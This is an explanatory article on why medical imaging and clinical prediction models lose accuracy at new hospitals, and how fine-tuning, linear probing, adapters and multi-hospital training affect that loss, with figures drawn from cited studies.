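The paper's text swaps sensitivity and specificity for its most extreme example, a network trained on ChestX-ray14 and tested on MIMIC-CXR. The text gives a sensitivity of 0.001 and a specificity of 0.999, while the results table gives the reverse. The table must be right, because the F1 score was 0.286 and F1 cannot exceed twice the sensitivity. A model that flags every image would also score 0.286 if one in six images were positive.

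A network can rank patients well at a new hospital and still have a low F1 score. One network trained on CheXpert had a higher AUROC on PadChest (0.880) than on CheXpert (0.816), but its F1 score fell from 0.683 to 0.305 because its specificity on PadChest was only 0.10 at the old threshold. A new threshold would probably recover much of the lost F1, but it would not help the networks trained on MIMIC-CXR that ranked CheXpert's patients at random.

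These losses are much larger than the ones in the chest X-ray studies by Zech and Chandrashekar, and they may be larger than usual. Similar designs sometimes gave very different results. Of two networks trained on MIMIC-CXR and tested on PadChest, ResNet101 scored 0.860 and the closely related ResNeXt101 scored 0.485. Rafferty and Rajan used one random seed throughout, so chance in training could account for some of these differences.

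### Failures behind a good average

The brain tumour models in the Federated Tumor Segmentation challenge transferred much better. *Towards fair decentralized benchmarking of healthcare AI algorithms* (Zenk, Baid and colleagues, 2025) describes how the organisers sent 41 models to 32 institutions on six continents, each of which ran them on its own MRI scans without releasing the images. Eight of the institutions had supplied test data for an earlier contest, and the other 24 had contributed nothing to the training data.

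The models had to outline three regions of a tumour. The Dice score measures how well two outlines agree. It is twice the volume they share, divided by the sum of their volumes. Outlines by two human experts typically score about 0.83 against each other. The top-ranked model had a median score above 0.9 at most institutions, including some that were not in its training data. Zenk and colleagues attribute this to the large and varied training set.

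The median scores do not show how badly the top model failed on some scans, both at institutions that had supplied training data and at new ones. In some of these failures, it marked damage from another illness as swelling around the tumour, or missed a small second growth away from the main one. A hospital therefore cannot assume that a model is safe for its patients just because the training set included its scans. As with the chest X-rays, the leading models had similar scores at any given institution, and scores differed more between institutions.

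Some of the apparent failures were errors in the reference outlines. An organiser inspected the outlines for 1,201 patients and found major faults in 125 (10.4%), such as empty outlines or blood marked as tumour. The results did not change significantly when Zenk and colleagues excluded these cases.

The average can also mislead when one harmless diagnosis dominates the data. In *NeuroPlast*, a paper mainly about a new component for neural networks, Vaussenat, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026) trained a network on skin photographs from Vienna and tested it on photographs from Barcelona. Overall accuracy fell from 81.7% to 65.2%. Sensitivity for melanoma, the most dangerous of the common skin cancers, fell from 45.2% to 18.6%, so the network missed more than four in five melanomas in Barcelona.

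The network was poor at detecting melanoma even in Vienna. Its overall accuracy there was respectable because it recognised ordinary moles, which made up 67% of the images. That accuracy was also slightly inflated, because photographs of the same mole could appear in both the training and test sets. When the team kept each mole's photographs in the same set, accuracy in Vienna was 79.5%. The team had trained this network without pretrained weights. Two pretrained networks did better in Vienna, but the team did not report their results in Barcelona. The fall in melanoma sensitivity shows that overall accuracy can be misleading, but it is weak evidence of how much a good current model would lose.

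The same paper describes a chest X-ray model that erred in the opposite direction. The model was trained on images of children in Guangzhou. On outside images from Qatar and Bangladesh, its accuracy fell from 97.9% to 79.5% because it flagged about 41% of the normal images, though it still caught 99.4% of pneumonia cases. The AUROC was still 0.949, so this model mostly needed a new threshold.

### A different kind of patient

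A model can encounter a new group of patients within the same hospital. In *Performance of Lung Cancer Prediction Models for Screening-detected, Incidental, and Biopsied Pulmonary Nodules*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) compared eight models that estimate whether a nodule, a small growth in the lung, is cancer. They used nine groups of patients from three settings: screening programmes, scans done for some other reason, and biopsies of suspicious nodules.

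No model was best in every clinical setting. Models that read a single CT scan did well on nodules from screening but poorly in the other settings. Models that used several scans over time or added clinical information did comparatively well on nodules found by chance. All eight models did poorly on nodules that doctors had biopsied because the scan was inconclusive. In RSNA's *Limits in Generalizability Plague Lung Cancer Predictive Models*, Li concludes that testing on one external dataset is not enough, and that developers need to test across clinical settings as well as institutions.

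Commercial models can also be less accurate than their developers report. Epic, an American supplier of hospital-record software, offered hospitals a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In a 2021 study, Andrew Wong and colleagues tested it on about 38,000 admissions at the University of Michigan's hospital. They measured an AUROC of 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. The model flagged 18% of admissions but missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis.

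Sepsis models perform far better than that on average. *AI-Based Sepsis Prediction in Hospitalized Adults* (2026) pooled 22 studies of predictions made more than four hours ahead and found an AUROC of 0.926. But the prediction interval ran from 0.685 to 0.986, so at a hospital that buys such a model, its ranking of patients by risk could be anywhere from mediocre to nearly perfect.

### Transfers that lost nothing

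Some models lose no measurable accuracy at a new hospital. *Identification of Patients With Congestive Heart Failure* (Sumsion, Davis and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that finds patients with heart failure in the records of two Boston hospitals, Massachusetts General and Beth Israel Deaconess. The model had an AUROC of 0.968 when it was trained and tested on a mixture of both hospitals' records. A version trained only at Beth Israel scored the same 0.968 at Massachusetts General, while a version trained only at Massachusetts General scored 0.927 at Beth Israel.

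The task helps to explain the success. The model mainly counts words in doctors' notes, rather than diagnosing heart failure from symptoms or scans. Its strongest clues are the phrase "congestive heart failure" and its abbreviation, which mean the same thing at both hospitals. An X-ray network has no such shared vocabulary. The same team of annotators also labelled both sets of notes, which left little room for annotation shift.

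The gap between the two directions is harder to interpret. Beth Israel's notes may have been harder to classify, or Massachusetts General's may have been worse training material. To distinguish these explanations, Sumsion and colleagues would have needed each model's score on notes from its own hospital, the comparison that made Zech's pneumonia results informative.

### When the outside score is higher

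Sixteen of the 86 algorithms in Yu and colleagues' review showed no drop in performance on outside data, and several improved. This can happen by chance in a small test, or because the outside cases are easier. Suppose a model ranks an ill patient above a healthy one 95% of the time if the disease is advanced and 75% of the time if it is early. At a hospital where 80% of the ill patients have early disease, its AUROC is 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.79. In an outside collection where only 20% do, the same model's AUROC is 0.91.

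The largest improvement in the review probably arose in this way, because it came from a public collection of breast ultrasound images that, according to the team that used it, contained very straightforward examples. Yu and colleagues call such scores "misleadingly high" and add that they may also occur because the outside images contain a marker or printed text that reveals the answer.

*Imaging-based machine learning for the diagnosis and prognosis of uveal melanoma* (2026) reviews models for a cancer of the eye, including one whose AUROC rose from 0.864 to 0.931 on patients from the Mayo Clinic. The review suggests the AUROC rose because growths turned malignant at a different rate there. But prevalence alone does not affect the AUROC, so a different rate would explain the rise only if the malignant growths were also easier to tell from the rest.

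In *Deep learning models for acute kidney injury prediction*, Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026) report both a fall and a rise in performance for the same networks. They trained three networks at one Korean hospital to detect sudden kidney damage from patients' records, then tested them at a second Korean hospital and on MIMIC-IV, a collection of American intensive care records. Each cell in the table gives the AUROC, then the share of flags that were correct.

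| Network | Source hospital (11.4% ill) | Second Korean hospital (10.7% ill) | MIMIC-IV (4.9% ill) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM-Attention | 0.950, 48% | 0.864, 32% | 0.956, 29% |
| Masked CNN | 0.961, 61% | 0.818, 24% | 0.963, 33% |
| ITE-Transformer | 0.924, 40% | 0.912, 38% | 0.962, 21% |

All three networks had a higher AUROC on the American records than on those from their home hospital, although the Korean hospital would seem more similar to it. Lee and colleagues point out that patients in intensive care have more pronounced disturbances before their kidneys fail, which gives a model a stronger signal. The study's selection rules may also have raised the AUROC. Patients with kidney damage needed at least 72 hours of earlier data to be included, while the others needed only 12 hours in all, and half of the American patients stayed for less than two days. A network could therefore have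 learned something from the length of the record alone.

Even with the better ranking, a smaller share of the flags was correct in the American data, mainly because kidney damage was less than half as common there as at the source hospital. At the second Korean hospital, kidney damage was almost as common as at the source, so the drop in the Masked CNN's share of correct flags from 61% to 24% reflects a real loss of accuracy.

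## What does fine-tuning on one hospital's data do to a network?

Fine-tuning changes a network's weights only to reduce its error on the target hospital's cases, so it does not protect accuracy on kinds of patients missing from the fine-tuning set. Accuracy on those patients can fall even when the pretrained features suit them perfectly, which can be shown in a network small enough to solve by hand.

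### Feature distortion

*Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) analyses a two-layer network. The first layer is a matrix B that turns the input x, a list of numbers, into a shorter list of features, Bx. The last layer has weights v, so the prediction is v·Bx. The loss is the sum over the hospital's cases of the squared error, (v·Bx − y)², where y is the correct output.

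Each training step moves the weights against the gradient of this loss. For a case with error e = v·Bx − y, the gradient with respect to B is 2e·v·xᵀ, so every change to B is built from the inputs of local patients. If a direction u is at right angles to all these inputs, then xᵀu = 0 and the features in that direction, Bu, never change. Kumar and colleagues call this uneven change feature distortion. It causes errors because the last layer is the same for all patients, and training adjusts it to fit the changed features.

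Suppose a patient's input has two numbers, the amount of shadow in the lung (a) and the amount of fluid around it (b), and the true severity is y = 0.6a + 0.8b. The network computes one feature, pa + qb, and multiplies it by v to predict y. Pretraining has already given p and q their ideal values, 0.6 and 0.8, but the last layer has not been trained for this task, so v starts at 0. No patient in the hospital's fine-tuning set has fluid around the lung, so b is always 0 in that set.

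Linear probing keeps p and q fixed and fits v to the local data. This requires 0.6v = 0.6, so v = 1, and the network is right for every patient, including those with fluid.

Full fine-tuning can fit the local data with any v and p whose product is 0.6. To see which pair it reaches, treat the steps as infinitely small, with sums over the local cases:

dv/dt = −2 Σ e·pa

dp/dt = −2 Σ e·va

dq/dt = 0

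The rate of change of v² is 2v·dv/dt, and that of p² is 2p·dp/dt. Both equal −4 Σ e·vpa, so v² and p² grow by the same amount. As q does not change, v² − (p² + q²), which is v² minus the squared length of B, stays constant throughout training. It starts at 0 − 1 = −1. With q still 0.8 at the end, v² = p² − 0.36. Combining this with vp = 0.6 gives

v⁴ + 0.36v² − 0.36 = 0

and so v ≈ 0.67 and p ≈ 0.90. The network now fits every local patient exactly. But for a patient with b = 1 and no shadow, it predicts 0.67 × 0.8 = 0.53 instead of 0.8.

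The feature for fluid is as good as before. Because p grew along with v, the local error reached zero while v was still too small for q. Stopping earlier would not have helped, because v was even smaller then. For larger networks of this kind, Kumar and colleagues proved that when the pretrained features are good enough, full fine-tuning leaves some error outside the directions of the training data throughout training.

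### Linear probing first, then full fine-tuning

Kumar and colleagues then tested real networks on ten non-medical benchmarks. In one, they trained on sketches and tested on photographs, clip art and paintings of the same kinds of object. In another, they trained on satellite images of North America and tested on images of Africa and Europe. For a hospital, the familiar data would come from patients like those in its fine-tuning set, and the shifted data would come from patients elsewhere or from local patients of a kind the set lacks.

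| Method | Average accuracy, familiar data | Average accuracy, shifted data |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Linear probing | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Linear probing, then full fine-tuning | 85.7% | 68.9% |

Linear probing beat full fine-tuning on eight of the ten shifted datasets. It still led, 67.1% to 61.3%, even when the team used the shifted data to choose the learning rate and stopping point.

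The two-step method in the last row had the best average on both kinds of data. In the worked example, linear probing brings v to 1 and the local error to zero, so the full fine-tuning that follows leaves the features unchanged. Real features are imperfect, so some error remains after linear probing, but full fine-tuning then starts close to a solution and changes the features less. On a benchmark of animal photographs, full fine-tuning alone moved the features of familiar images by an average distance of 0.0188, while the two-step method moved them by 0.0011. The extra step adds little training time because it trains only one layer.

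The same measurements also show how much a real network differs from the linear model, in which fine-tuning doesn't move features at all in directions absent from the training data. Full fine-tuning of the real network moved the features of shifted images by 0.0167, almost as far as those of familiar images. Real images from two sources share most of their visual structure, so changing the features of one source's images also changes those of the other's.

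The effect of fine-tuning also depends on whether the network already has a last layer trained for the task. A hospital that adapts a general-purpose network needs a new last layer, usually with random or zero weights, which is the case Kumar and colleagues analysed. If the hospital imports a finished pneumonia model instead, the last layer is already trained. As long as that layer is still roughly right for the new images, the hospital gets much of the benefit of linear probing without doing it.

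Linear probing loses its advantage when the pretrained features are poor or the shift is very small. If the features in the example were (0.8, 0.6), linear probing on patients who vary equally in a and b could do no better than v = 0.96, which gives shadow too much weight and fluid too little. Full fine-tuning on the same patients could correct the features themselves. When Kumar and colleagues used a weaker pretrained network, full fine-tuning scored 71% on shifted data and linear probing scored 66%. Full fine-tuning also did better when the shift was very small, scoring 92.3% to linear probing's 82.7% on a dataset collected almost exactly like the training data.

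### The same comparison in medical networks

*Transfer Learning Strategies for Pathological Foundation Models* (2025) found the predicted reversal in brain tumour slides. The study trained networks on 254 cases from one institution and tested them on 698 from EBRAINS, an outside collection. With large networks pretrained on pathology slides, full fine-tuning was only marginally better than linear probing on the institution's own cases and significantly worse on the outside ones. With conventional networks, including one pretrained on everyday photographs, full fine-tuning did at least as well as linear probing on both. This fits the condition that the reversal depends on good pretrained features, since everyday photographs are a poorer preparation for reading tumour slides.

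*From Adults to Children* compares eight networks that were trained on chest X-rays of adults and then tested on X-rays of children without any further training. The table gives each network's AUROC, averaged over five labels, and lists the networks in order of their score on adults after linear probing.

| Network | Adults, linear probing | Children, linear probing | Children, full fine-tuning |
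|---|---|---|---|
| RAD-DINO | 0.923 | 0.792 | 0.788 |
| MedCLIP | 0.920 | 0.793 | 0.765 |
| BiomedCLIP | 0.854 | 0.750 | 0.718 |
| DINOv2 | 0.834 | 0.572 | 0.711 |
| BioViL-T | 0.807 | 0.392 | 0.682 |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.776 | 0.561 | 0.664 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.744 | 0.468 | 0.508 |
| CLIP | 0.732 | 0.530 | 0.685 |

Full fine-tuning raised the average score on children from 0.607 to 0.690, but all of the gain came from the five networks whose frozen features were least useful on adults. The three with the best features gained nothing or got worse on children, although full fine-tuning improved all eight on adults. Kumar and colleagues' theory predicts this pattern, but the study tested only eight networks, some findings were rare in the children's images, and DenseNet's score varied by about 0.08 between training runs. The study did not try linear probing followed by full fine-tuning.

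Other results are mixed on whether to keep the network frozen. *Adaptation of Foundation Models for Medical Image Analysis* (2025) reports that linear probing, which trains only a final layer, had the lowest validation AUROC of the methods tried, 0.595. In *Why Invariance is Not Enough for Biomedical Domain Generalization* (2026), researchers fine-tuned a network whose features were already stable across different kinds of scan. Both partial and full fine-tuning did worse on every dataset than the researchers' own method, which keeps the network frozen. They had an interest in that outcome, but they give the same explanation as the worked example, that a loss computed only on familiar images doesn't guarantee good performance on others.

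*Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis*, which covers 705 studies, found no consistent relation between the number of weights a method changes and how well the network generalises. Only 173 of the studies (24.5%) had confirmed external validation. The rest could show that fine-tuning helped on data similar to the training data, but not whether it made the network worse on data from other hospitals.

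### Which layer to train

Practitioners commonly fine-tune only the last layer or last few layers, assuming that early layers detect edges and textures that are useful everywhere. A new scanner changes those low-level patterns, so for acquisition shift it may be better to fine-tune the early layers instead.

We can show this in the worked example by moving the finished network, with v = 1 and features (0.6, 0.8), to a hospital whose scanner makes every shadow look 1.5 times as large. The correct rule for the new images is y = 0.4a + 0.8b. The local fine-tuning set again contains nobody with fluid, so it shows only that y = 0.4a.

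| Layers trained | v | Features | Prediction for b = 1 (correct: 0.80) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last only | 0.67 | (0.60, 0.80) | 0.53 |
| Both | 0.91 | (0.44, 0.80) | 0.73 |
| First only | 1.00 | (0.40, 0.80) | 0.80 |

All three versions fit the local data perfectly, but only the one with a new first layer identifies fluid correctly, because nothing had changed except how shadows appear in the image.

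Now suppose the scanner is the same but the new hospital's radiologists give every patient a severity grade two-thirds as high. The correct rule becomes y = 0.4a + 0.53b, and training only the last layer gives the right answer for everyone. The hospital's data from patients without fluid are identical in the two cases, so no amount of such data can show which layer to train. The hospital has to know whether its scanner or its grading is different.

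Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022) tested this idea on real networks in *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*. They trained each network on a large source dataset, fine-tuned one block of layers on a small target dataset, and measured accuracy on new images from the target. Fine-tuning the first block worked best when the target images were blurred or otherwise corrupted. A middle block worked best when the target contained different subtypes of the same classes, and the last layer worked best when the relation between features and labels had changed. These three changes correspond roughly to acquisition shift, population shift and annotation shift.

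One of the datasets Lee and colleagues used was Camelyon17, which contains images of lymph node tissue from several hospitals. The network was 86.2% accurate at the target hospital before fine-tuning. Training all layers raised this to 92.3%, and training only the first layer, which converts patches of the image into numbers, raised it to 95.6%. Training only the last layer gave 90.1%, and training the last three gave 87.5%, barely better than no fine-tuning. Lee and colleagues attribute the first layer's advantage to differences in lighting between the hospitals. On satellite images from different regions, training the last three layers worked better than training only the first (44.9% versus 36.0%).

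Training one block has an advantage because target data is scarce. With few images, full fine-tuning changes layers that were already right, fitting them to chance features of the sample. In an experiment on corrupted photographs, the gap between training the first block and training the whole network narrowed as Lee and colleagues added target images. On Camelyon17, the gaps were also smaller with a different version of the training algorithm. It is also hard to know in advance which block is best to train. Lee and colleagues tried two automatic rules based on the gradients, which could beat full fine-tuning but not the best block chosen by hand.

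Later medical results support the general point more than any particular rule. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* cites an experiment by Nouyed and colleagues, who trained only the last two blocks of RETFound, a network for eye images. Accuracy was 77.1%, compared with 86.8% when they left the network frozen. Doing the same with another network, MedSigLIP, made almost no difference. *Fine-Tuning Approach for Segmentation of Gliomas in Brain Magnetic Resonance Images* describes adapting a brain tumour network to scans from a particular facility. Training every layer worked best in a first comparison, and training a well-chosen subset of blocks later did about as well, but no better.

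*Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) examines how a change of scanner affects the features inside H-Optimus-0, a large pathology network. When several scanners digitise the same tissue, each scanner's features form a cloud of similar shape, and the clouds differ mostly in position. If this displacement were exactly the same for every image, it could be subtracted without retraining the network. The researchers also fine-tuned the network and tested whether its features could match images of the same tissue from different scanners. Matching improved in the middle layers as well as at the output, so fine-tuning had reduced the scanner's influence gradually through the network. With suitable training, changing many layers can therefore make features more robust instead of distorting them.

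### Forgetting

Forgetting is a loss of accuracy on earlier data caused by training on new data. Feature distortion is one cause, because the last layer changes while some features do not change with it. Forgetting can also happen more directly. Old and new images pass through the same weights, so a change that helps with the new images can damage the features of the old ones. Training does not reverse this damage because the training loss no longer includes any old images.

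In *Transferable Low-Rank Convolutional Bases for Onboarding Unseen Medical Imaging Modalities*, Prangon, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to sort kidney CT scans and brain MRI scans into four diagnoses each, then fine-tuned it to sort chest X-rays into four others. This is an extreme case, because a change of imaging method is much larger than the usual difference between two hospitals.

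Full fine-tuning reached 94.1% accuracy on chest X-rays, but accuracy fell from 99.05% to 26.67% on kidney scans and from 90.93% to 32.53% on brain scans. Random guessing would score about 25%. The network may still have some of the information it needed for the old tasks. Retraining the old last layers on the new features would test this, but Prangon and colleagues did not report doing so. They used a learning rate of 0.001, which makes each training step large. Fine-tuning at a lower learning rate on images of the same kind from another hospital should reduce accuracy less.

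A network can also forget severely when the task stays the same. Zhao and Chen (2025), in *Data Efficiency and Transfer Robustness in Biomedical Image Segmentation*, studied Cellpose, a program that outlines cells in many kinds of microscope image. They fine-tuned it on images of stained tissue, and its performance on the original images collapsed. Mixing 5–10% of the original training data back in restored that performance, but mixing in all of the original data could interfere with learning the new images.

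This remedy, called replay, takes little computation but needs images from the source hospital, which privacy rules often prevent a target hospital from getting. The alternative is to leave the shared weights unchanged.

### Adapters

An adapter is a small set of new weights added to a frozen network. The most common type is low-rank adaptation (LoRA). If a layer multiplies its input by a matrix W, LoRA keeps W fixed and trains two thin matrices whose product is added to it. For a layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs, W has 262,144 weights, while thin matrices of size 512 × 16 and 16 × 512 have 16,384 in total. Removing the thin matrices restores the original network exactly.

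Prangon and colleagues compared adapters in different places with linear probing and full fine-tuning.

| What they trained | Weights trained | Accuracy on chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| New last layer only | 2,052 | 70.4% |
| Adapter near the output | 67,588 | 84.6% |
| Adapter in the image-processing layers | 69,636 | 89.2% |
| Whole network | 1,841,424 | 94.1% |

With an adapter, accuracy on kidney and brain scans did not change, because the original weights stayed fixed. Accuracy on chest X-rays was about five percentage points lower than with fine-tuning the original weights, and larger adapters did not reduce the difference. The two adapters were nearly the same size, so the 4.6-point difference between them came from their position. The network had not been trained on X-rays, and an adapter near the output can only recombine features that the network already computes.

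Part of an adapter can also be reused. Prangon and colleagues froze one of the two thin matrices in each adapted layer after training on CT and MRI, then trained only the other for X-rays. Accuracy was 87.3%, compared with 81.2% when the frozen matrix was random. The public datasets did not identify patients, so images of the same person may have been in both the training and test sets. That could have inflated all the accuracies, though it matters less for comparing the methods.

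Adapters prevent forgetting only if the old tasks run without the new adapter or with their own adapters. *Sparse Spectral LoRA* (2026) reports an experiment in which a single LoRA adapter was trained on one medical dataset and then on another from a different field. Performance on the first dataset fell by more than 50%. The frozen network had not changed, but training on the second dataset had overwritten what the adapter had learned from the first.

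Training only a small number of weights does not guarantee that a network will still work on unfamiliar images. In *When Adaptation Hurts*, Haralovic, Akkaraju and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned MedSAM, a network that outlines whatever a user has marked with a box, on photographs of skin lesions and compared its Dice scores with those of the original network. On a second collection of skin photographs, the test closest to a change of hospital, a standard adapter improved the score by 0.026 and full fine-tuning by 0.008. On breast ultrasound and mammograms, the adapter lowered the score by 0.176 and full fine-tuning by only 0.018, although full fine-tuning trained about 20 times as many weights.

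Haralovic and colleagues used a learning rate ten times higher for the adapters than for full fine-tuning, so the adapters' few weights may have moved much further. This could explain why the result seems to contradict the case for changing as little as possible. The size of the change in the network's computations is a better guide to performance on unfamiliar images than the number of weights changed. In their measurements, versions of MedSAM did worse on those images the more their output layers had drifted from the original. The correlations were around 0.7, though many of the data points came from the same images and so were not independent. Drift in the layers that first process the image was almost unrelated to the loss in performance. An adapter confined to those early layers lost only 0.043 on the unfamiliar images, but it also gave no average improvement on skin photographs.

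### One hospital or many

If a hospital uses its own copy of a model only on its own patients, a loss of accuracy elsewhere harms nobody. The hospital can choose whichever method does best on a local test set, and in these studies full fine-tuning usually gave the best results on familiar data. The remaining risk is that the fine-tuning set does not represent the hospital's future patients. A set collected over one summer contains few influenza cases, and one collected before a new scanner arrives contains none of its images. For patients who have influenza or are imaged on the new scanner, the hospital is in the same position as the hospital in the worked example that had no cases with fluid.

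A company or hospital group that runs one model at many sites cannot accept such losses, because fine-tuning the shared weights for one hospital changes the model for all of them. It could give each hospital a fully fine-tuned copy, but would then have to store, test and update every copy separately. Or it could keep one frozen network and give each hospital a small part of its own, such as a last layer. *Training a high-performance retinal foundation model with half-the-data* gives an idea of the difference in size. A fully fine-tuned version of one eye network has 303,302,657 weights, while a local last layer for a smaller network has 385. The shared network also needs to compute each image's features only once, however many last layers use them.

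Training only the last layer on a hospital's data is enough when the network's frozen features suit that hospital's images, as they may when only prevalence or labelling differs. When a new scanner has changed the features, an adapter in the earlier layers can correct more than a new last layer can, provided each hospital keeps its own adapter. If several hospitals fine-tune their own copies of a shared model, the order in which they train the layers matters. *A Closer Look at Personalized Fine-Tuning in Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2025) studied participants who each adapt a jointly trained network to their own data. Their copies often overfitted the local data, even after careful tuning of the training settings. Training the last layer first (linear probing) and then the whole network gave a better balance between local accuracy and keeping what the shared network had learned.

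## How well does fine-tuning on local data work, and how much data does it take?

In a 2025 *NEJM AI* study of 23 hospitals in 12 countries, Chen and colleagues found that fine-tuning on about 50 local X-rays cut a model's average error by about a quarter. The model measures the distance from the tip of a breathing tube to the carina, the point where the windpipe divides. This distance matters because a tube that sits too low may supply only one lung, and one that sits too high can slip out.

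Osaka Metropolitan University, one of the participating institutions, describes the design in *Improving Medical AI Accuracy through Continual Learning* (2025). The hospitals supplied chest X-rays of 2,313 adults, mostly from 2021. The researchers compared three versions of the model with radiologists' measurements.

| Version of the model | Average error |
|---|---|
| Original | 16.39 mm |
| Fine-tuned only at the hospital where it would be used | 12.49 mm |
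| Trained at one hospital after another | 10.58 mm |

These errors are large enough to matter to a patient. *Evaluation of the impact of artificial intelligence-assisted image interpretation* (2025) defines a correct position as 30–70 mm above the carina. A tube in the middle of that range would still read as correctly placed with a 16 mm error. But if a tube is correctly placed at 35 mm, even the best version's average error could produce a reading of about 24 mm and a false report that the tube is too low.

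An average also doesn't show how the errors are spread. *Development of Automatic Endotracheal Tube and Carina Detection* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2022), from an unrelated team in Taiwan, reported an average error of about 5.5 mm for an earlier tube detector, with a standard deviation of 6.3 mm. Since the size of an error can't be negative, a standard deviation larger than the average means that a few errors were much larger than the rest. An average of 10.5 mm could come from a model that is wrong by about 10.5 mm on every X-ray, or from one that is wrong by 5 mm on nine X-rays and 60 mm on the tenth. The second model is more dangerous, so a hospital also needs to know how often the error exceeds, say, 20 mm.

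### Why training at many hospitals can work better

The most accurate version used continual learning, in which each hospital fine-tunes the model on its own 50 labelled X-rays, then passes the new weights, but not the images, to the next hospital. After the twentieth hospital, the model has been fine-tuned on 1,000 X-rays, compared with 50 for a copy fine-tuned at that hospital alone.

With only fifty X-rays, a network can fit peculiarities of those patients. X-rays from other hospitals have different peculiarities but show the same anatomy, so training on them too favours features that work across hospitals. The model trains last at the hospital that will use it, so if it forgets anything, it should mainly get worse on X-rays from the earlier hospitals.

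*Week 262*, an issue of the newsletter Doctor Penguin, reports that accuracy improved as more hospitals contributed. It also calls the method simpler than federated learning, in which hospitals train copies of a model in parallel and a central server repeatedly combines their weights. Pranav Rajpurkar, who co-edits the newsletter, had invited the Osaka team to join the study.

Other hospitals' data probably help most where local data are scarce. *Simulating Federated Learning to Enable Multi‐Hospital Collaboration for Lumbopelvic Alignment Estimation* (2025) compared local and federated training for measuring the sacral slope, an angle at the base of the spine. At two hospitals with few images, models trained only on local data had average errors of 11.1° and 16.5°, compared with 5.4° and 6.9° for federated training. At two hospitals with more images, federated training reduced the error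 by less than 2°.

In the 23-hospital study, the travelling model had both local images and far more images in total, and the three-way comparison cannot separate the effects of these two advantages. The study therefore doesn't show that training a model at one hospital after another is the best way to use their images.

### A local model that missed more cancer

A colonoscopy study from Japan had a more mixed result. In *Persistent Cross-Institutional Domain Shift in Narrow-Band Imaging Classification of Colorectal Lesions*, Nomiya, Kikuchi and colleagues (2026) tested networks that grade abnormal growths in the bowel, using images from Sendai Open Hospital and Hirosaki University Hospital. Both hospitals used the same endoscope models and video system over the same period, but 21.1% of Sendai's images were highly magnified, compared with 0.8% of Hirosaki's. Low-grade dysplasia, the mildest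 class, made up a quarter of the lesions at Sendai but almost two-thirds at Hirosaki.

The networks sort small square patches of each image into background and four classes of lesion. Three networks trained at Sendai labelled an average of 71.1% of Hirosaki's patches correctly, compared with 77.0% for networks trained at Hirosaki. The table gives the sensitivity for each class.

| Class | Lesions at Sendai | Lesions at Hirosaki | Sensitivity at Hirosaki, Sendai networks | Sensitivity at Hirosaki, local networks |
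|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background | – | – | 89.6% | 95.7% |
| Low-grade dysplasia | 53 | 257 | 20.4% | 65.4% |
| High-grade dysplasia | 120 | 126 | 67.5% | 41.7% |
| Superficially invasive cancer | 20 | 11 | 3.6% | 17.5% |
| Deeply invasive cancer | 17 | 8 | 30.1% | 16.0% |

Background patches made up 65% of the total, so they dominate the overall accuracy, as the harmless moles did in Vienna. On lesion patches alone, the Sendai networks were 37% accurate and the local networks 42%, based on the published counts.

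The local networks were much better at recognising low-grade dysplasia but missed more high-grade dysplasia and more deeply invasive cancer. The Sendai networks found more high-grade dysplasia partly because they overused the label, giving it to 63% of all lesion patches. Overuse doesn't fully explain the difference, because the Sendai networks also had a higher F1 score for this class (0.46 compared with 0.42), and F1 takes false alarms into account. The local networks also made worse mistakes on deeply invasive cancer, labelling 31% of its patches as background or low-grade dysplasia, compared with 18% for the Sendai networks.

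A shortage of examples may explain much of this. Each local network trained on two-thirds of Hirosaki's lesions, which included only about five deeply invasive cancers, while Sendai had 17. The two hospitals had similar numbers of high-grade dysplasia lesions, but Sendai had 840 images of them and Hirosaki had 126. Superficially invasive cancer is an exception, since sensitivity rose even though Hirosaki had fewer examples. With only 11 lesions in that class, one or two unusual ones could change the result considerably.

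Nomiya and colleagues started the Hirosaki networks from ImageNet weights instead of fine-tuning the Sendai networks, so they compared importing a finished model with training a new one locally. Fine-tuning might have preserved some of what the Sendai networks had learned from Sendai's cancers, or feature distortion might have erased it.

The study also cannot show how much accuracy the Sendai networks lost in the move. They had labelled 98% of patches correctly at Sendai, but that figure is not comparable with the 71.1% and 77.0% because the data were split differently. The developers of the Sendai networks divided the data by patch. Neighbouring patches share three-quarters of their area, so nearly the same patch could appear in both training and testing. For the Hirosaki networks, the team kept all patches from one lesion on the same side of the split.

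### From two images to twenty-seven

Gao, Hart and Sullivan (2026), in *Cross-Device Transfer of a Hospital-Trained Fetal Head Circumference Model*, measured how the benefit of fine-tuning changes as a clinic adds images. Their network outlines a fetus's head on an ultrasound image, and software then calculates the circumference. They trained it on about 800 images from hospital machines, and its average error on other images from those machines was 2.3 mm. On images from a $1,350 handheld probe at a clinic in the US state of Georgia, its measurements differed by an average of 16 mm from those made on a hospital machine the same day.

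The team then fine-tuned the network on between 2 and 27 of the clinic's images. They tested each version on a patient whose image it had not trained on, and repeated this for 18 patients. The table compares the results with the hospital's measurements and with tracings that an annotator drew by hand on the handheld images. (The untouched network's error is slightly higher here than above because the team used a simpler way of preparing the images.)

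| Training images | Error against hospital record | Error against hand tracing | Errors above 40 mm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17.06 mm | 9.49 mm | 5.6% |
| 2 | 18.38 mm | 11.79 mm | 10.0% |
| 4 | 17.94 mm | 10.59 mm | 7.8% |
| 8 | 16.93 mm | 9.53 mm | 6.7% |
| 16 | 15.69 mm | 9.53 mm | 4.4% |
| 27 | 16.00 mm | 8.67 mm | 3.3% |

Fine-tuning on two images made the network significantly worse at reproducing the tracings and nearly doubled the share of very large errors. Each doubling of the training set then reduced the error by about 0.75 mm, but with four images the network was still slightly worse than before fine-tuning, and no number up to 27 improved it significantly. With only 18 patients, the study could reliably detect only an improvement of about 3 mm or more, and the largest observed improvement was 1.4 mm.

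Training on two images might have done less harm with fewer or smaller steps. Gao and colleagues used 600 training steps for every version, so with two images the network trained on altered copies of the same two heads for all 600 steps. They had also checked the learning rate only with 27 images.

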